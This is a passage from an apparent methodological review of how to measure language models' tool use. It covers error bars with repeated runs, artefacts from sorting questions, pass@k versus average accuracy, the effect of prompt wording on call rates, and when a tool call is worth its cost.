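Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nk).

Here p is the model's true success rate on a question, the share of correct answers it would give over unlimited runs. Var(p) is the variance of p across questions, and E[p(1 − p)] is the mean of p(1 − p) across questions. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. About 95% of the time, the measured average lies within two standard errors of the accuracy the model would have on all questions of that kind.

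If the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(p) is 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6. For 30 questions, this gives the following standard errors.

| Runs per question | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 5.9 |
| 32 | 5.4 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 |

A common mistake is to treat the 240 answers as independent, which gives a standard error of only 3.2 points. That would be correct if each answer came from a different question. Eight runs of the same question share its difficulty, so they provide less information about other questions. With the same 240 runs, an experimenter could test 60 questions four times each and get a standard error of 4.6 points, but having fewer runs per question makes it harder to tell whether the model needs a tool for a particular question.

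Sometimes only the questions in the test matter, for example if they are a company's 30 standard requests. The first term of the formula then drops out, and the standard error with eight runs is 2.6 points. Researchers should therefore state whether their error bars cover other questions or only other runs.

Agents that make many tool calls also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of model, harness and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) ten times each on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. For each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a lead of two or three points in a single run may be luck. They calculate that, with typical variation, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement requires about nine runs per agent, and a one-point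 improvement requires 36.

Those run counts apply to the same 500 tasks. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from run-to-run variation to about 0.5 points. As an estimate of how well the agent would do on other tasks of this kind, the ten-run average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for a single run.

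Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation between runs, so it can't replace repeated runs. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave the same 200 maths problems to the same Qwen3-8B model twice at temperature zero. Sixteen answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse when up to 64 requests ran at once, and four did when requests ran one at a time. The main cause was that the server processes requests in batches, which can slightly alter the model's calculations.

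A small difference between runs can grow through the tool calls. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, and the other searched a whole directory. The run that searched the single file went on to put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other solved the task.

A temperature of zero can also change the result the experiment is meant to measure. In another harness, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

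### Comparing the same questions with and without tools

Runs with and without tools normally use the same questions, so an experimenter can subtract the two scores for each question and average the differences. A question that is hard in both conditions then has little effect on the comparison. If dᵢ is the accuracy on question i with tools minus the accuracy without them, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n, where n is the number of questions.

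In the example with 30 questions and eight runs in each condition, treating the two averages as unrelated gives their difference a standard error of 8.3 points. If the true success rates with and without tools have a correlation of 0.9, the differences by question have a standard error of only 4.4 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 6.5. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction in variance at a third for a correlation of 0.5 and no variation between runs, but his formula gives a half.)

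Adding runs also helps more in this kind of comparison, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from variation between runs. With the correlation of 0.9, going from eight runs to 32 in each condition lowers the standard error from 4.4 to 3.0 points.

The differences by question also show whether a small average change hides large changes in opposite directions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two generations of a small Qwen model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten runs of each. The newer model scored 2.8 points higher overall. It did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, and the median change on these questions was 90 percentage points. The experiment did not involve tools, but the average gain from a tool is also the net result of improvements on some questions and declines on others.

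A single task can also account for much of a small lead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks and by 0.300 on one task in that family. The test had no repeated runs, so nobody could tell whether the 0.300 advantage would recur.

### How sorting can create a gain and a loss

Suppose a model has exactly a 50% chance of answering each question in a large set correctly, with or without a tool. An experimenter runs each question eight times without the tool, labels it simple if at least four runs are correct and complex otherwise, and then runs it eight more times with the tool.

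| Group | Share of questions | Correct in the runs used for sorting | Correct with the tool | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 64% | 60.7% | 50.0% | −10.7 points |
| Complex | 36% | 31.2% | 50.0% | +18.8 points |

Regression to the mean makes the tool seem to hurt on simple questions and help on complex ones, a plausible but false result. Items picked for an extreme noisy score tend to score less extremely when measured again. Here, the simple questions are the ones on which the model was lucky in the first eight runs. That luck does not carry over to new runs, so the score on them falls back to 50%. The score on the complex questions rises to 50% for the same reason.

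To avoid this, an experimenter can sort the questions on one set of no-tool runs and take the no-tool score from another. In the example, a fresh set would score 50% in both groups, and the apparent effects would disappear. An experimenter who has done 16 no-tool runs can use eight to sort and eight to score, then swap the halves and average the results. Some questions will still land in the wrong group, but the chance results that put them there no longer count toward the no-tool score.

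In their compression study, Rinberg and colleagues took questions that Anthropic's small model Haiku had answered correctly and used them to test a question-and-answer protocol between Haiku and the larger model Opus. On AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the protocol seemed to turn 69% to 83% of the correct answers into wrong ones. But when Haiku attempted the same questions again without the protocol, it got 59% of the AIME questions and 83% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions wrong. Most of the apparent damage came from selecting questions that Haiku had answered correctly once.

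Cacioli saw a similar pattern between two versions of a small Llama model. Among questions that the older version got right at most 20% of the time, 163 improved reliably and none got worse. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Some of this is unavoidable, since scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Cacioli does not think regression to the mean explains everything, because the Llama model got worse in physics and the Qwen model in law.

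Running the unchanged condition twice shows how large such effects are. Xu and colleagues ran the same untrained Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME questions in two sets of 128 runs. The model got 25 questions wrong in every run of the first set, but solved seven of them in the second, each in exactly one run. A study that trained the model between the two sets could have credited the training with those seven. A tool study can make the same check by sorting questions by their results in one set of no-tool runs, then treating a second no-tool set as the tool condition. Any apparent gain or loss is an artefact, because the model had no tools in either set.

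### What remains of the results on school maths

Zeng and colleagues describe only one set of eight no-tool runs, which they use both to sort the questions and to supply the no-tool scores. The changes they report for simple and complex questions therefore include some of this bias.

Recombining the two groups removes it, because the score on the whole test is the average of the two group scores, weighted by the number of questions in each. That score does not depend on how the questions were grouped. The table shows the recombined scores for seven of the models on GSM8K.

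| Model | Change on simple questions | Change on complex questions | All questions: no tool → Python available | Change on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −4.3 | +5.8 | 95.3 → 91.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −11.5 | +51.0 | 85.2 → 83.0 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −16.8 | +35.9 | 85.5 → 76.0 | −9.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.9 | +45.2 | 36.4 → 69.7 | +33.3 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | +7.1 | +33.5 | 82.0 → 92.0 | +10.0 |
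| ReTool-32B | −6.3 | −0.8 | 94.9 → 88.8 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 | +2.2 | 96.1 → 94.6 | −1.5 |

Zeng and colleagues give group sizes for 15 of their 16 models. Thirteen of the 15 were less accurate on the whole test when Python was available, and the median change was a loss of 4.1 points. The exceptions were SimpleTIR-7B and Haiku 4.5, though Haiku's no-tool score is probably too low. The finding that these models generally did worse on GSM8K with Python in this harness therefore does not depend on the sorting.

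GPT-5.2's loss of 3.8 points is about four times a cautious estimate of its standard error, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. Gemini's loss of 2.2 points is only about one and a half times its standard error, estimated the same way. Per-question differences might give a clearer answer, but we can't calculate them from the published averages.

Gemini's loss on simple questions is real even though its overall loss is small. Sorting errors mostly affect questions that a model gets right about half the time, and Gemini cannot have had many of those, because its no-tool runs failed on only 2% of attempts at simple questions and succeeded on only 12% of attempts at complex ones. Given these scores, the average bias would be less than one point on simple questions and at most about five on complex ones. Recombining therefore removed little bias from Gemini's results.

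The bias can matter more on AIME. Qwen3-8B got its 33 simple questions right in only 74% of the no-tool runs, so many of them could be near the dividing line. By the same calculation, the bias could average between five and six points, and the true gain on those questions could be several times the reported 0.8 points. The bias is far too small to explain GPT-5.2's loss of 47.5 points on simple AIME questions.

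Luck in the no-tool runs affects the call counts less, because the calls were counted in separate runs with Python available. It can put questions in the wrong group, which makes a real difference in calls between simple and complex questions look smaller, but it cannot create one. On GSM8K, few questions were near the dividing line for most models, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain why most models made nearly as many calls on simple questions as on complex ones.

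### How the number of runs changes a label

Cheng and colleagues require a correct answer in every no-tool run before they count a tool as unnecessary. A question with a success rate of 95% passes this test 77% of the time with five runs, 60% with ten and 46% with 15.

A check by Cheng and colleagues shows the effect. The table gives the share of questions that counted as needing a tool, averaged over their four models.

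| No-tool runs per question | Arithmetic | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.2% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 32.0% | 28.2% |
| 15 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Each added run gave the models another chance to make a mistake, and one mistake was enough to change the label, so the difference between the rows does not mean the models got worse. If the models' calls stay the same, more runs will relabel some unneeded calls as needed and some correctly skipped calls as missing. Rates of tool overuse from a study with five runs and a study with 15 are therefore not comparable, even if both require a perfect record.

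Even a model that gets ten answers out of ten right could have a true success rate as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 95% would take 59 correct answers in a row.

Adding runs makes the labels from the at-least-half rule more stable, except for questions with a success rate very close to 50%. It does not make the rule stricter. An even number of runs can produce ties, however. Zeng and colleagues count four successes out of eight as simple, which is why 64% of the questions in the invented example landed in that group. With seven or nine runs, the split would have been 50/50.

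A clearer method is to choose the required success rate first and then do enough runs to estimate the model's actual rate on each question. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose such a measure in *Beyond Pass@k*. Their Cover@τ is the share of questions on which a model's success rate is at least τ. A developer could set τ at 0.95 for invoices and 0.8 for a quiz, and neither threshold would change with the number of runs. The developer could put questions with estimated rates close to τ in a separate group for uncertain cases.

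### One correct answer in 1,024

The weakest possible rule is to require only one correct answer among many runs, as Zeng and colleagues do with avg@1024. A program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of passing this rule on an AIME question (1 − (999/1000)¹⁰²⁴), so it would pass on about 38 of the test's 60 questions. Models do not guess every answer equally often, so the figure for a model that is only guessing could be higher or lower. The problem is smaller on GSM8K, which has no fixed list of possible answers.

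Dragoi and colleagues found the problem in practice on a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B got every question right at least once in 8,192 attempts, although its success rate on many of them was low. The researchers attribute this result to the small number of possible answers.

Requiring more than one correct run helps rule out random guessing, because a random program would rarely get any of the 60 AIME questions right six or more times in 1,024 tries. But six correct answers in 1,024 is a success rate of only 0.6%, which is too low to make a tool call redundant even if the model found those answers by sound reasoning.

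### When avg@k and pass@k disagree about a tool

Giving a model a tool can move its average accuracy and its chance of at least one correct run in opposite directions. Suppose a model without tools has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. With a tool, it always answers 70 of them correctly and always gets the other 30 wrong. The tool raises average accuracy from 50% to 70%, but over two independent runs, the expected share of questions answered correctly at least once falls from 75% to 70%.

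| Measure | No tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| avg@8 | 50% | 70% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 70% |
| Chance that all eight runs are correct | 0.4% | 70% |

The tool raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 points for someone who asks each question once, but lowers it by almost 30 points for someone who can run each question eight times and recognise a correct answer. A programmer with reliable automatic tests may be able to do this, but most users cannot. The eight attempts may also contain eight times as many tool calls, so a study that reports pass@8 should count the calls in all eight runs.

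Dragoi and colleagues show why the two measures differ. If G(τ) is the share of questions with a success rate of at least τ, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ.

For k = 1, every value of τ has the same weight, so the result is the average accuracy. For k = 8, half the weight falls on success rates below 8.3%. Pass@8 therefore mainly measures whether the model has at least a small chance of success.

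Real agents have similar gaps. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the software tasks on average. Its pass@5 was 52.9%, but the chance that all five runs would succeed was 15.5%. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), average accuracy and pass@k for large k can move in opposite directions. The paper recommends reporting pass@k at several values of k from 1 to 256.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, used pass@256 to argue that Python extends what a model can do. They tested 512 hard competition problems. On 15.4% of them, a version of Qwen3-8B with Python succeeded at least once in 256 runs while the text-only model never did. The reverse happened on 1.8%. The difference is large, but they had trained the Python version with reinforcement learning and compared it with the original Qwen3-8B, so some of the gain may come from training. Pass@256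 also doesn't show how much Python would improve a single attempt.

The average over repeated runs does not show how correct answers are distributed across questions. A model with a 50% success rate on every question has the same average as one that always gets half the questions right and always gets the others wrong. The first model may benefit from a tool on every question, while the second needs one on only half of them. Reporting avg@k together with the share of questions whose success rate exceeds one or two thresholds would show the difference.

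### Averages of calls and the records behind them

Average call counts raise a similar problem. The 16 models in Zeng and colleagues' data made an average of 0.87 unnecessary calls per simple question, or 0.93 if one averages the three group means instead. Both averages hide a range from 0.09 calls for GLM-4.6 to 3.09 for ReTool-32B. Without ReTool-32B, they would fall to 0.73 and 0.75, respectively. Neither average predicts how often another model will call a tool, because the 16 models are not a random sample. A developer would learn more from the figure for the model in question, or from a chart of all 16.

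Averages for a single model can also hide large variation between questions and runs. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to run code earlier in its solutions. On AIME 2025, the average number of rounds of code per question rose from 1.3 to 3.3, with no clear change in accuracy. The increase was much larger on the exam's thirtieth question, where the median rose from two calls to 13. Four of 16 runs made no calls on that question before the training. Afterwards, all 16 made calls, and a quarter made more than 20.

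Only records of individual runs can show what an average hides. For each run, an experimenter should save the question, condition, prompt, settings, harness version, every call and its result, the final answer and the score. The record should also show whether the run ended normally, hit a limit or failed because of a lost connection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* criticises the usual table with one score per system because it leaves out this history.

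With such records, other researchers can subtract scores question by question, sort the questions using half the runs and score them on the other half, or apply a different threshold. They can also correct a scoring mistake without repeating the runs. With records like these from Zeng and colleagues' test, they could check whether Haiku's missing correct answers were in a format the scorer rejected, and whether GPT-5.2's newly wrong runs on AIME contained any tool calls.

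## Separating how often a model calls from how well it answers when it calls

Records of individual runs also show whether a model's accuracy changed because it called its tools more or less often, or because it answered better or worse once it had decided. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, separate the two with the formula

accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀).

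Here c is the call rate, a₁ is the accuracy of runs with at least one call, and a₀ is the accuracy of runs with none. The formula is true by definition, because a share c of the runs has accuracy a₁ and the remaining 1 − c has accuracy a₀.

Suppose a model answers correctly in 98% of runs with a call and 45% of runs without one. If it calls in 90% of runs, its overall accuracy is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.927. Someone then rewords the prompt, and the model calls in only 60% of runs. Its overall accuracy falls to 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.53 = 0.768, although its accuracy with a call and its accuracy without one are unchanged. A developer who saw only the two overall scores might look for a fault in the tool.

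### Splitting a change in accuracy

In practice, the call rate and the two accuracies often change together. Suppose that under the new wording a₀ also rises, from 0.45 to 0.55. Accuracy is then 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.43 = 0.808, a fall of 0.119 from the original 0.927. The drop attributed to the call rate depends on whether we change the call rate or a₀ first.

| | Part due to the call rate | Part due to a₀ | Total |
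|---|---|---|---|
| Call rate changes first | −0.159 | +0.040 | −0.119 |
| a₀ changes first | −0.129 | +0.010 | −0.119 |
| Average of the two | −0.144 | +0.025 | −0.119 |

Neither order is more correct, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski average the results of the two orders, which is known as a Shapley split. The call-frequency part is the change in c multiplied by the average of the old and new values of a₁ − a₀. The rest is the conditional-accuracy part, which covers changes in both a₁ and a₀. They compare each wording with the pooled results for all the wordings.

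Demographers have long used the same arithmetic. *Arriaga meets Kitagawa. Life expectancy decomposition with population subgroups* (Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós, 2024) uses a version from 1955 to split the gap in life expectancy between Spanish women and men into a part that comes from differences in education and a part that comes from differences in life expectancy at the same level of education.

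### Why a₁ − a₀ is not the effect of a call

The model chooses when to call the tool, so the runs with and without a call contain different questions. The difference a₁ − a₀ therefore does not isolate the benefit of calling the tool.

Suppose a model without tools answers 60 easy questions with 95% accuracy and 40 hard ones with 10% accuracy. It calls a tool only on the hard questions, which raises its accuracy on them to 70%. Its accuracy is then 0.70 when it calls (a₁) and 0.95 when it doesn't (a₀). The difference, a₁ − a₀, is −0.25, so the calls look harmful even though they raise accuracy on the hard questions by 60 percentage points. If the model instead called the tool only on the easy questions, and the tool didn't change its accuracy, the difference would be 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, and the calls would wrongly appear to help a lot.

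The value a₀ is also not the accuracy the model would have without tools, since Paturi and colleagues found that when a tool is merely available, models can get questions wrong that they would answer correctly without it.

Comparing no-tool and forced-tool runs of the same question avoids this problem. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for every question, as does *CoBRA* (2026), a method for training models to decide when to call. CoBRA runs each version only once and relies on many questions to reduce noise, so its estimate for any one question is weak.

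### The same questions in five wordings

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether tools make comparisons between models more stable when the wording of a question changes. They used six open models, the largest of which was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and questions from five domains. Questions on molecules, graphs and written music had four answer options, while those on financial tables and mathematics required a numerical answer. Each question came in five wordings, none of which mentioned tools. For example, one wording ended with "Reply with a single letter" and another with "Respond with only the option letter".

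For each pair of models, the accuracy difference under a given wording is the first model's accuracy minus the second's. The pair's wording spread is the largest of these differences minus the smallest. If the first model leads by 10 points under its best wording and trails by 4 under its worst, the spread is 14 points, or 0.14. A large spread means that the comparison depends heavily on how the questions are worded.

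They then ran the questions under several conditions.

| Condition | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | The question, which it must answer at once |
| Reasoning without tools | The question and room to write out its working |
| Supplied report | The question with the tool's output already in the prompt, and no call to make |
| Plain-text tool loop | A description of the tools, which it can call by writing a line of text |
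| Empty tools | The same loop, but every tool answers "no information" |
| Native interface | The working tools, called through the model's own structured format |

If a comparison is stable when the report is supplied but unstable in the tool loop, the information itself is not causing the instability. The empty tools give a rough estimate of how much the calling procedure hurts performance. Unlike the useless calculator in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, they are provided without telling the model to rely on them.

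Qwen3-8B was asked for the number of non-hydrogen atoms in a molecule, with the question worded five ways. Under four wordings, it called the right tool and answered correctly. The fifth showed the molecule before the question, and the model started counting in prose, reached its token limit without calling a tool, and got the answer wrong. With the report in the prompt, it answered correctly under all five wordings.

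### How much of the instability came from the call rate

Before the experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski predicted that tools would halve the wording spread of every pair. Instead, tools often increased it. For molecules, the median spread was 0.17 with the plain-text loop and 0.02 with the report supplied. In four of the 15 pairs, the order of the two models reversed between wordings, and each model led by more than five points under at least one wording. No pair reversed when the models reasoned without tools.

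To see how much of this came from the call rate, they split each model's accuracy changes into the two parts described above. If D is the accuracy difference between two models under a wording, and F is the difference between their call-frequency parts, the share due to the call rate is

Cov(D, F) / Var(D),

where the covariance and variance are taken across wordings. A share of 1 means that the call rate accounts for all of the movement in the comparison. The figure can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, if the two parts move in opposite directions. It describes changes in the difference between two models, so a share of 0.94 does not mean that 94% of a model's accuracy comes from its calls.

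The table gives this share, along with the average accuracy of the six models in percent, calculated from the published scores.

| Domain | Reasoning without tools | Empty tools | Working tools | Share due to call rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 53.2 | 44.0 | 92.2 | 0.94 |
| Graphs | 88.0 | 74.8 | 93.5 | 0.75 |
| Music | 42.8 | 41.7 | 54.8 | 0.57 |
| Tables | 70.3 | 44.7 | 53.0 | 0.06 |
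| Mathematics | 77.3 | 64.8 | 67.7 | 0.07 |

The share is high for molecules because the tools there compute the answer directly. When a model called one, it was right in 97% to 100% of runs under every wording, so its overall accuracy depended almost entirely on how often it called.

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, called a tool in half of its molecule runs and got 75% right overall. If it was right in about 98% of the runs with a call, the formula gives an accuracy of about 52% for the other half, the same as its score when it had to answer directly. Qwen3-30B-A3B got nearly everything right with tools, 25 points more than Phi-4, but the gap was only two points when the report was supplied. Phi-4's lower score with tools comes mostly from calling less often, but a leaderboard that showed only the scores with tools would make it look much worse at these questions.

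### Why tools lowered accuracy on tables and mathematics

On tables, all six models did worse with tools than when they reasoned without them. On mathematics, four of the six did.

The tools in these two domains return only parts of an answer, such as a row of a table or the result of a calculation. The model still has to decide what to look up, write a valid request and combine the results. On average, models scored 8.3 points higher on tables and 2.9 points higher on mathematics with working tools than with empty ones. But with empty tools they scored 25.6 and 12.5 points lower than when reasoning without tools, so the calling procedure appears to have lowered scores more than the returned information raised them.

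Much of that drop in accuracy probably came from the harness, which allowed six calls per run and 256 tokens per step. A model that reached either limit had to answer at once. Llama-3.1-8B used up its calls in 61% of table runs and 71% of mathematics runs. With the native interface, these figures fell to 8% and 20%. The native interface also raised Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on tables from 46% to 63%, still below its 74% without tools.

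The empty tools may also exaggerate the downside. Four of the models used up all their calls in 17% to 68% of table runs, and they might have stopped sooner if the tools had returned something useful.

The call rate explains little in either domain, but for different reasons. On mathematics, the call rates of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B changed by at most 10 points between wordings, too little to have much effect. On tables, the same three models' call rates changed by 29 to 45 points, but accuracy depended more on other factors, such as which values the model looked up and what it did with them. Comparisons can also be unstable for reasons largely unrelated to the call rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on mathematics with tools varied by 36 points between wordings, and every mathematics comparison that tools made less stable involved this model.

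### A call rate may not hold under another prompt

In further tests on molecules, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed one feature of the tool loop at a time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each model's call rate then varied across the five wordings. The last column gives the number of comparisons in which the spread was clearly wider than with direct answers. Each pair of models accounts for four comparisons, because the molecules came in four notations.

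| Change | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons with a wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 27 | 22 | 10 of 12 |
| Four times the token budget | 41 | 25 | not tested | 4 of 4 |
| Same answer-format sentence in every wording | 35 | 21 | 8 | 7 of 12 |
| Second tool description | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 12 |
| Third tool description | 34 | 30 | 11 | 9 of 12 |
| Half of the tool reports wrong | 42 | 25 | 23 | 0 of 12 |

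The second description of the same tools raised Phi-4's average call rate from 50% to 94%, so the rate depended on the description as well as the model. With the native interface, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B called a tool in every molecule run, whatever the wording.

The last row is a good check on the explanation. When half the reports are wrong, a₁ falls to around 50%, close to a₀. The call rates vary as much as before, but a₁ − a₀ is now so small that the variation hardly affects accuracy.

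Small differences in wording sometimes had a very large effect on how often a model called a tool. Qwen2.5-72B, an older and larger model, called a tool in at most 3% of molecule runs under "Respond with only the option letter" and in at least 61% under each of the other four wordings, although those also asked for a letter. When all five wordings ended with the same sentence, it called a tool in every run. Dropping one wording would not have solved the problem, because the six main models barely agreed on which wordings led to more calls.

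A model's call rate can stay steady while the items it calls a tool on change. Mistral-Small-24B's call rate on graphs varied by only six points between wordings, but on 38% of the items, it called a tool under some wordings and not others.

The exact numbers warrant caution because the tests used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the main runs were at temperature zero with short token budgets (256 tokens per run for molecules). The larger budget made little difference to Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, so truncation is unlikely to explain their changing call rates. But with thinking mode enabled, Qwen3-8B's call rate on molecules fell from 84% to 12%, which makes it hard to predict how current reasoning models would behave.

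The counts of wider comparisons are exploratory. Before correction for multiple tests, the statistical test gave false alarms in 12% of simulations with no real difference for one type of comparison, rather than the intended 5%. The results also depend on the choice of wordings. Tools made 37 molecule comparisons less stable than reasoning did, but only six remained clearly less stable when the analysis allowed for other possible wordings. It is safer to conclude that wording can change a comparison this much than to expect a spread of 0.17 elsewhere.

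Other work also suggests that call rates depend on the prompt. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, changed a single verb in coding requests to Qwen3-8B. The average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutral requests and 0.004 for requests with verbs such as "discuss". The drop is partly reasonable, since someone who asks to discuss a function may not want the model to run anything. Gong and colleagues also selected tasks on which the verb changed the model's decision, so the difference would probably be smaller on unselected tasks.

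Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that instructions to use a tool "if in doubt" make Claude Opus 4.6 call it too often, but gives no call rates.

A setting outside the prompt can prevent a model from calling tools. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) found that several open models stopped calling tools when the software forced their output into a fixed JSON format. The software blocked every token that did not fit the format, including those needed to start a call. An evaluator cannot tell from a call rate of zero in such a setup whether the model would otherwise have called a tool.

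A model's call rate can change a lot while its accuracy barely changes. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on factual questions that carried an irrelevant source label and on maths problems that did not. After training, adding the label to GSM8K problems raised the agent's search rate from 0.9% to 40.1% but lowered its accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. Before training, the label had almost no effect on how often the agent searched.

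## Weighing the gain from a call against its cost

The irrelevant label in the last of those experiments lowered the agent's accuracy by 1.4 points and made it search on about 39 more of every 100 questions. If searches are free, the lost accuracy is the only harm. But if each search costs a cent and a correct answer is worth ten cents, the extra searches cost at least $0.0039 per question, compared with $0.0014 for the lost accuracy.

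Zeng and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a rule. Let p₀ be the model's chance of answering a question correctly without a call, p₁ its chance with one, R the value of a correct answer and c the extra cost of the call. The call is worth making if p₁R − c is greater than p₀R, or in other words if

p₁ − p₀ > c/R.

With R = $0.10 and c = $0.01, a call is worth its cost only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. A rise from 60% to 75% would justify the call, but a rise to 65% would not. If the model already gets the question right at least 90% of the time without the tool, no call can be worth its cost.

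The extra cost of a call includes tokens, waiting time and any fee, minus the cost of any reasoning the call replaces. The rule assumes that a wrong answer does no damage. If a wrong answer costs the user $0.90, a correct one is worth $1.00 more than a wrong one, so the same one-cent call is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by more than one percentage point.

### The same calls at three prices

With Python, SimpleTIR-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 7.07 percentage points on simple questions, with an average of 1.20 calls per question, and by 33.48 points on complex ones, with an average of 1.83. If a correct answer is worth ten cents, those gains are worth $0.0071 and $0.0335 per question, so the calls are worthwhile only if they cost less than that.

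| Price per call | Cost per simple question | Cost per complex question | Where the calls pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | $0.0012 | $0.0018 | on both |
| $0.01 | $0.0120 | $0.0183 | on complex questions only |
| $0.02 | $0.0240 | $0.0366 | on neither |

The model's behaviour is identical in all three rows.

If calls carry no penalty, any gain in accuracy justifies one, however small. Zeng and colleagues argue that this is true for a model in training when the reward depends only on the final answer, so overuse is a rational response. To test this, they continued training two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers. This penalty is small enough that a gain of 2.5 points in accuracy always offsets one call. Even so, compared with training on correctness alone, it reduced the 7B model's average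 over three maths tests from 5.1 tool-call turns per question to 1.7, while accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Many of the missing calls must have contributed very little. The average accuracy loss includes a 4.2-point drop on AIME 2024, although that exam has only 30 questions.

### Needing help and getting it

The rule requires an estimate of p₁ − p₀, and Wu and colleagues measured that difference question by question. They tested six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each without a tool, with tool use forced, and with tool use optional. In three tasks the tool was web search: describing 500 entities taken from real ChatGPT conversations, answering 500 questions from real users, and answering 314 short factual questions. In the other three it was a free calculator: solving 1,319 word problems with large numbers (GSM-Hard), computing 1,000 products of several factors,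 and squaring 1,000 numbers of up to 40 digits.

A model's need for a tool is different from the utility of calling it. A model needs help with a question if its no-tool score falls below an acceptable level. The utility of a call is the forced-tool score minus the no-tool score. A model with a perfect no-tool score cannot gain anything from a call, so need limits utility. But a model can need help and still gain nothing, because the tool may return nothing useful or the model may misuse the result.

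On the entity task, a judge model split each description into claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of correct claims. Call rates are in brackets.

| Model | No-tool | Forced-tool | Optional-tool | Better of the two, chosen in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
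| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |

GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the entities and gained nothing on average. Mistral never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score by 0.13. An appendix table gives different counts, with 172 searches for Mistral and 342 (68%) for Qwen. For Mistral, zero is more believable, because it scored the same when the tool was optional as when it had no tool.

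Whether Qwen should decide when to search or always search depends on the price of a search. If a fully correct description is worth ten cents and each search costs one cent, letting Qwen decide yields a net gain of $0.0044 per entity, compared with $0.0010 for always searching. If each search costs a tenth of a cent instead, always searching comes out slightly ahead, at $0.0100 to $0.0094, provided its 0.01 lead in the score is real.

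Wu and colleagues also sorted GPT-OSS-120B's scores into three bands: low (up to 0.1), middle, and high (0.9 and above). Without search, 350 entities scored in the low or middle band, so the model needed help with them. A forced search moved 154 of these (44%) into a higher band. It also moved 48 of the 150 entities that the model described well alone (32%) into a lower band. The band stayed the same for 58% of all 500 entities, so the researchers conclude that calls are often redundant.

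That conclusion is probably too strong. Of the 290 unchanged cases, 175 stayed in the middle band, which is so wide that a score could rise from 0.2 to 0.8 without leaving it. About 300 entities scored higher with the search than without it, roughly twice the number that moved up a band. Some of the movement in both directions is also regression to the mean.

Some of the damage from searching is easy to explain, though. When asked about "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS described the colour and scored 1. With search, most of the results in its context were about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. It described the club instead and scored 0.58.

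A model that chooses well when to search can score higher than it would by always searching or never searching. On the questions from real users, GPT-OSS scored 0.53 without search, 0.45 when it had to search, and 0.57 when it chose for itself and searched 38% of the time.

### Spending a limited number of calls

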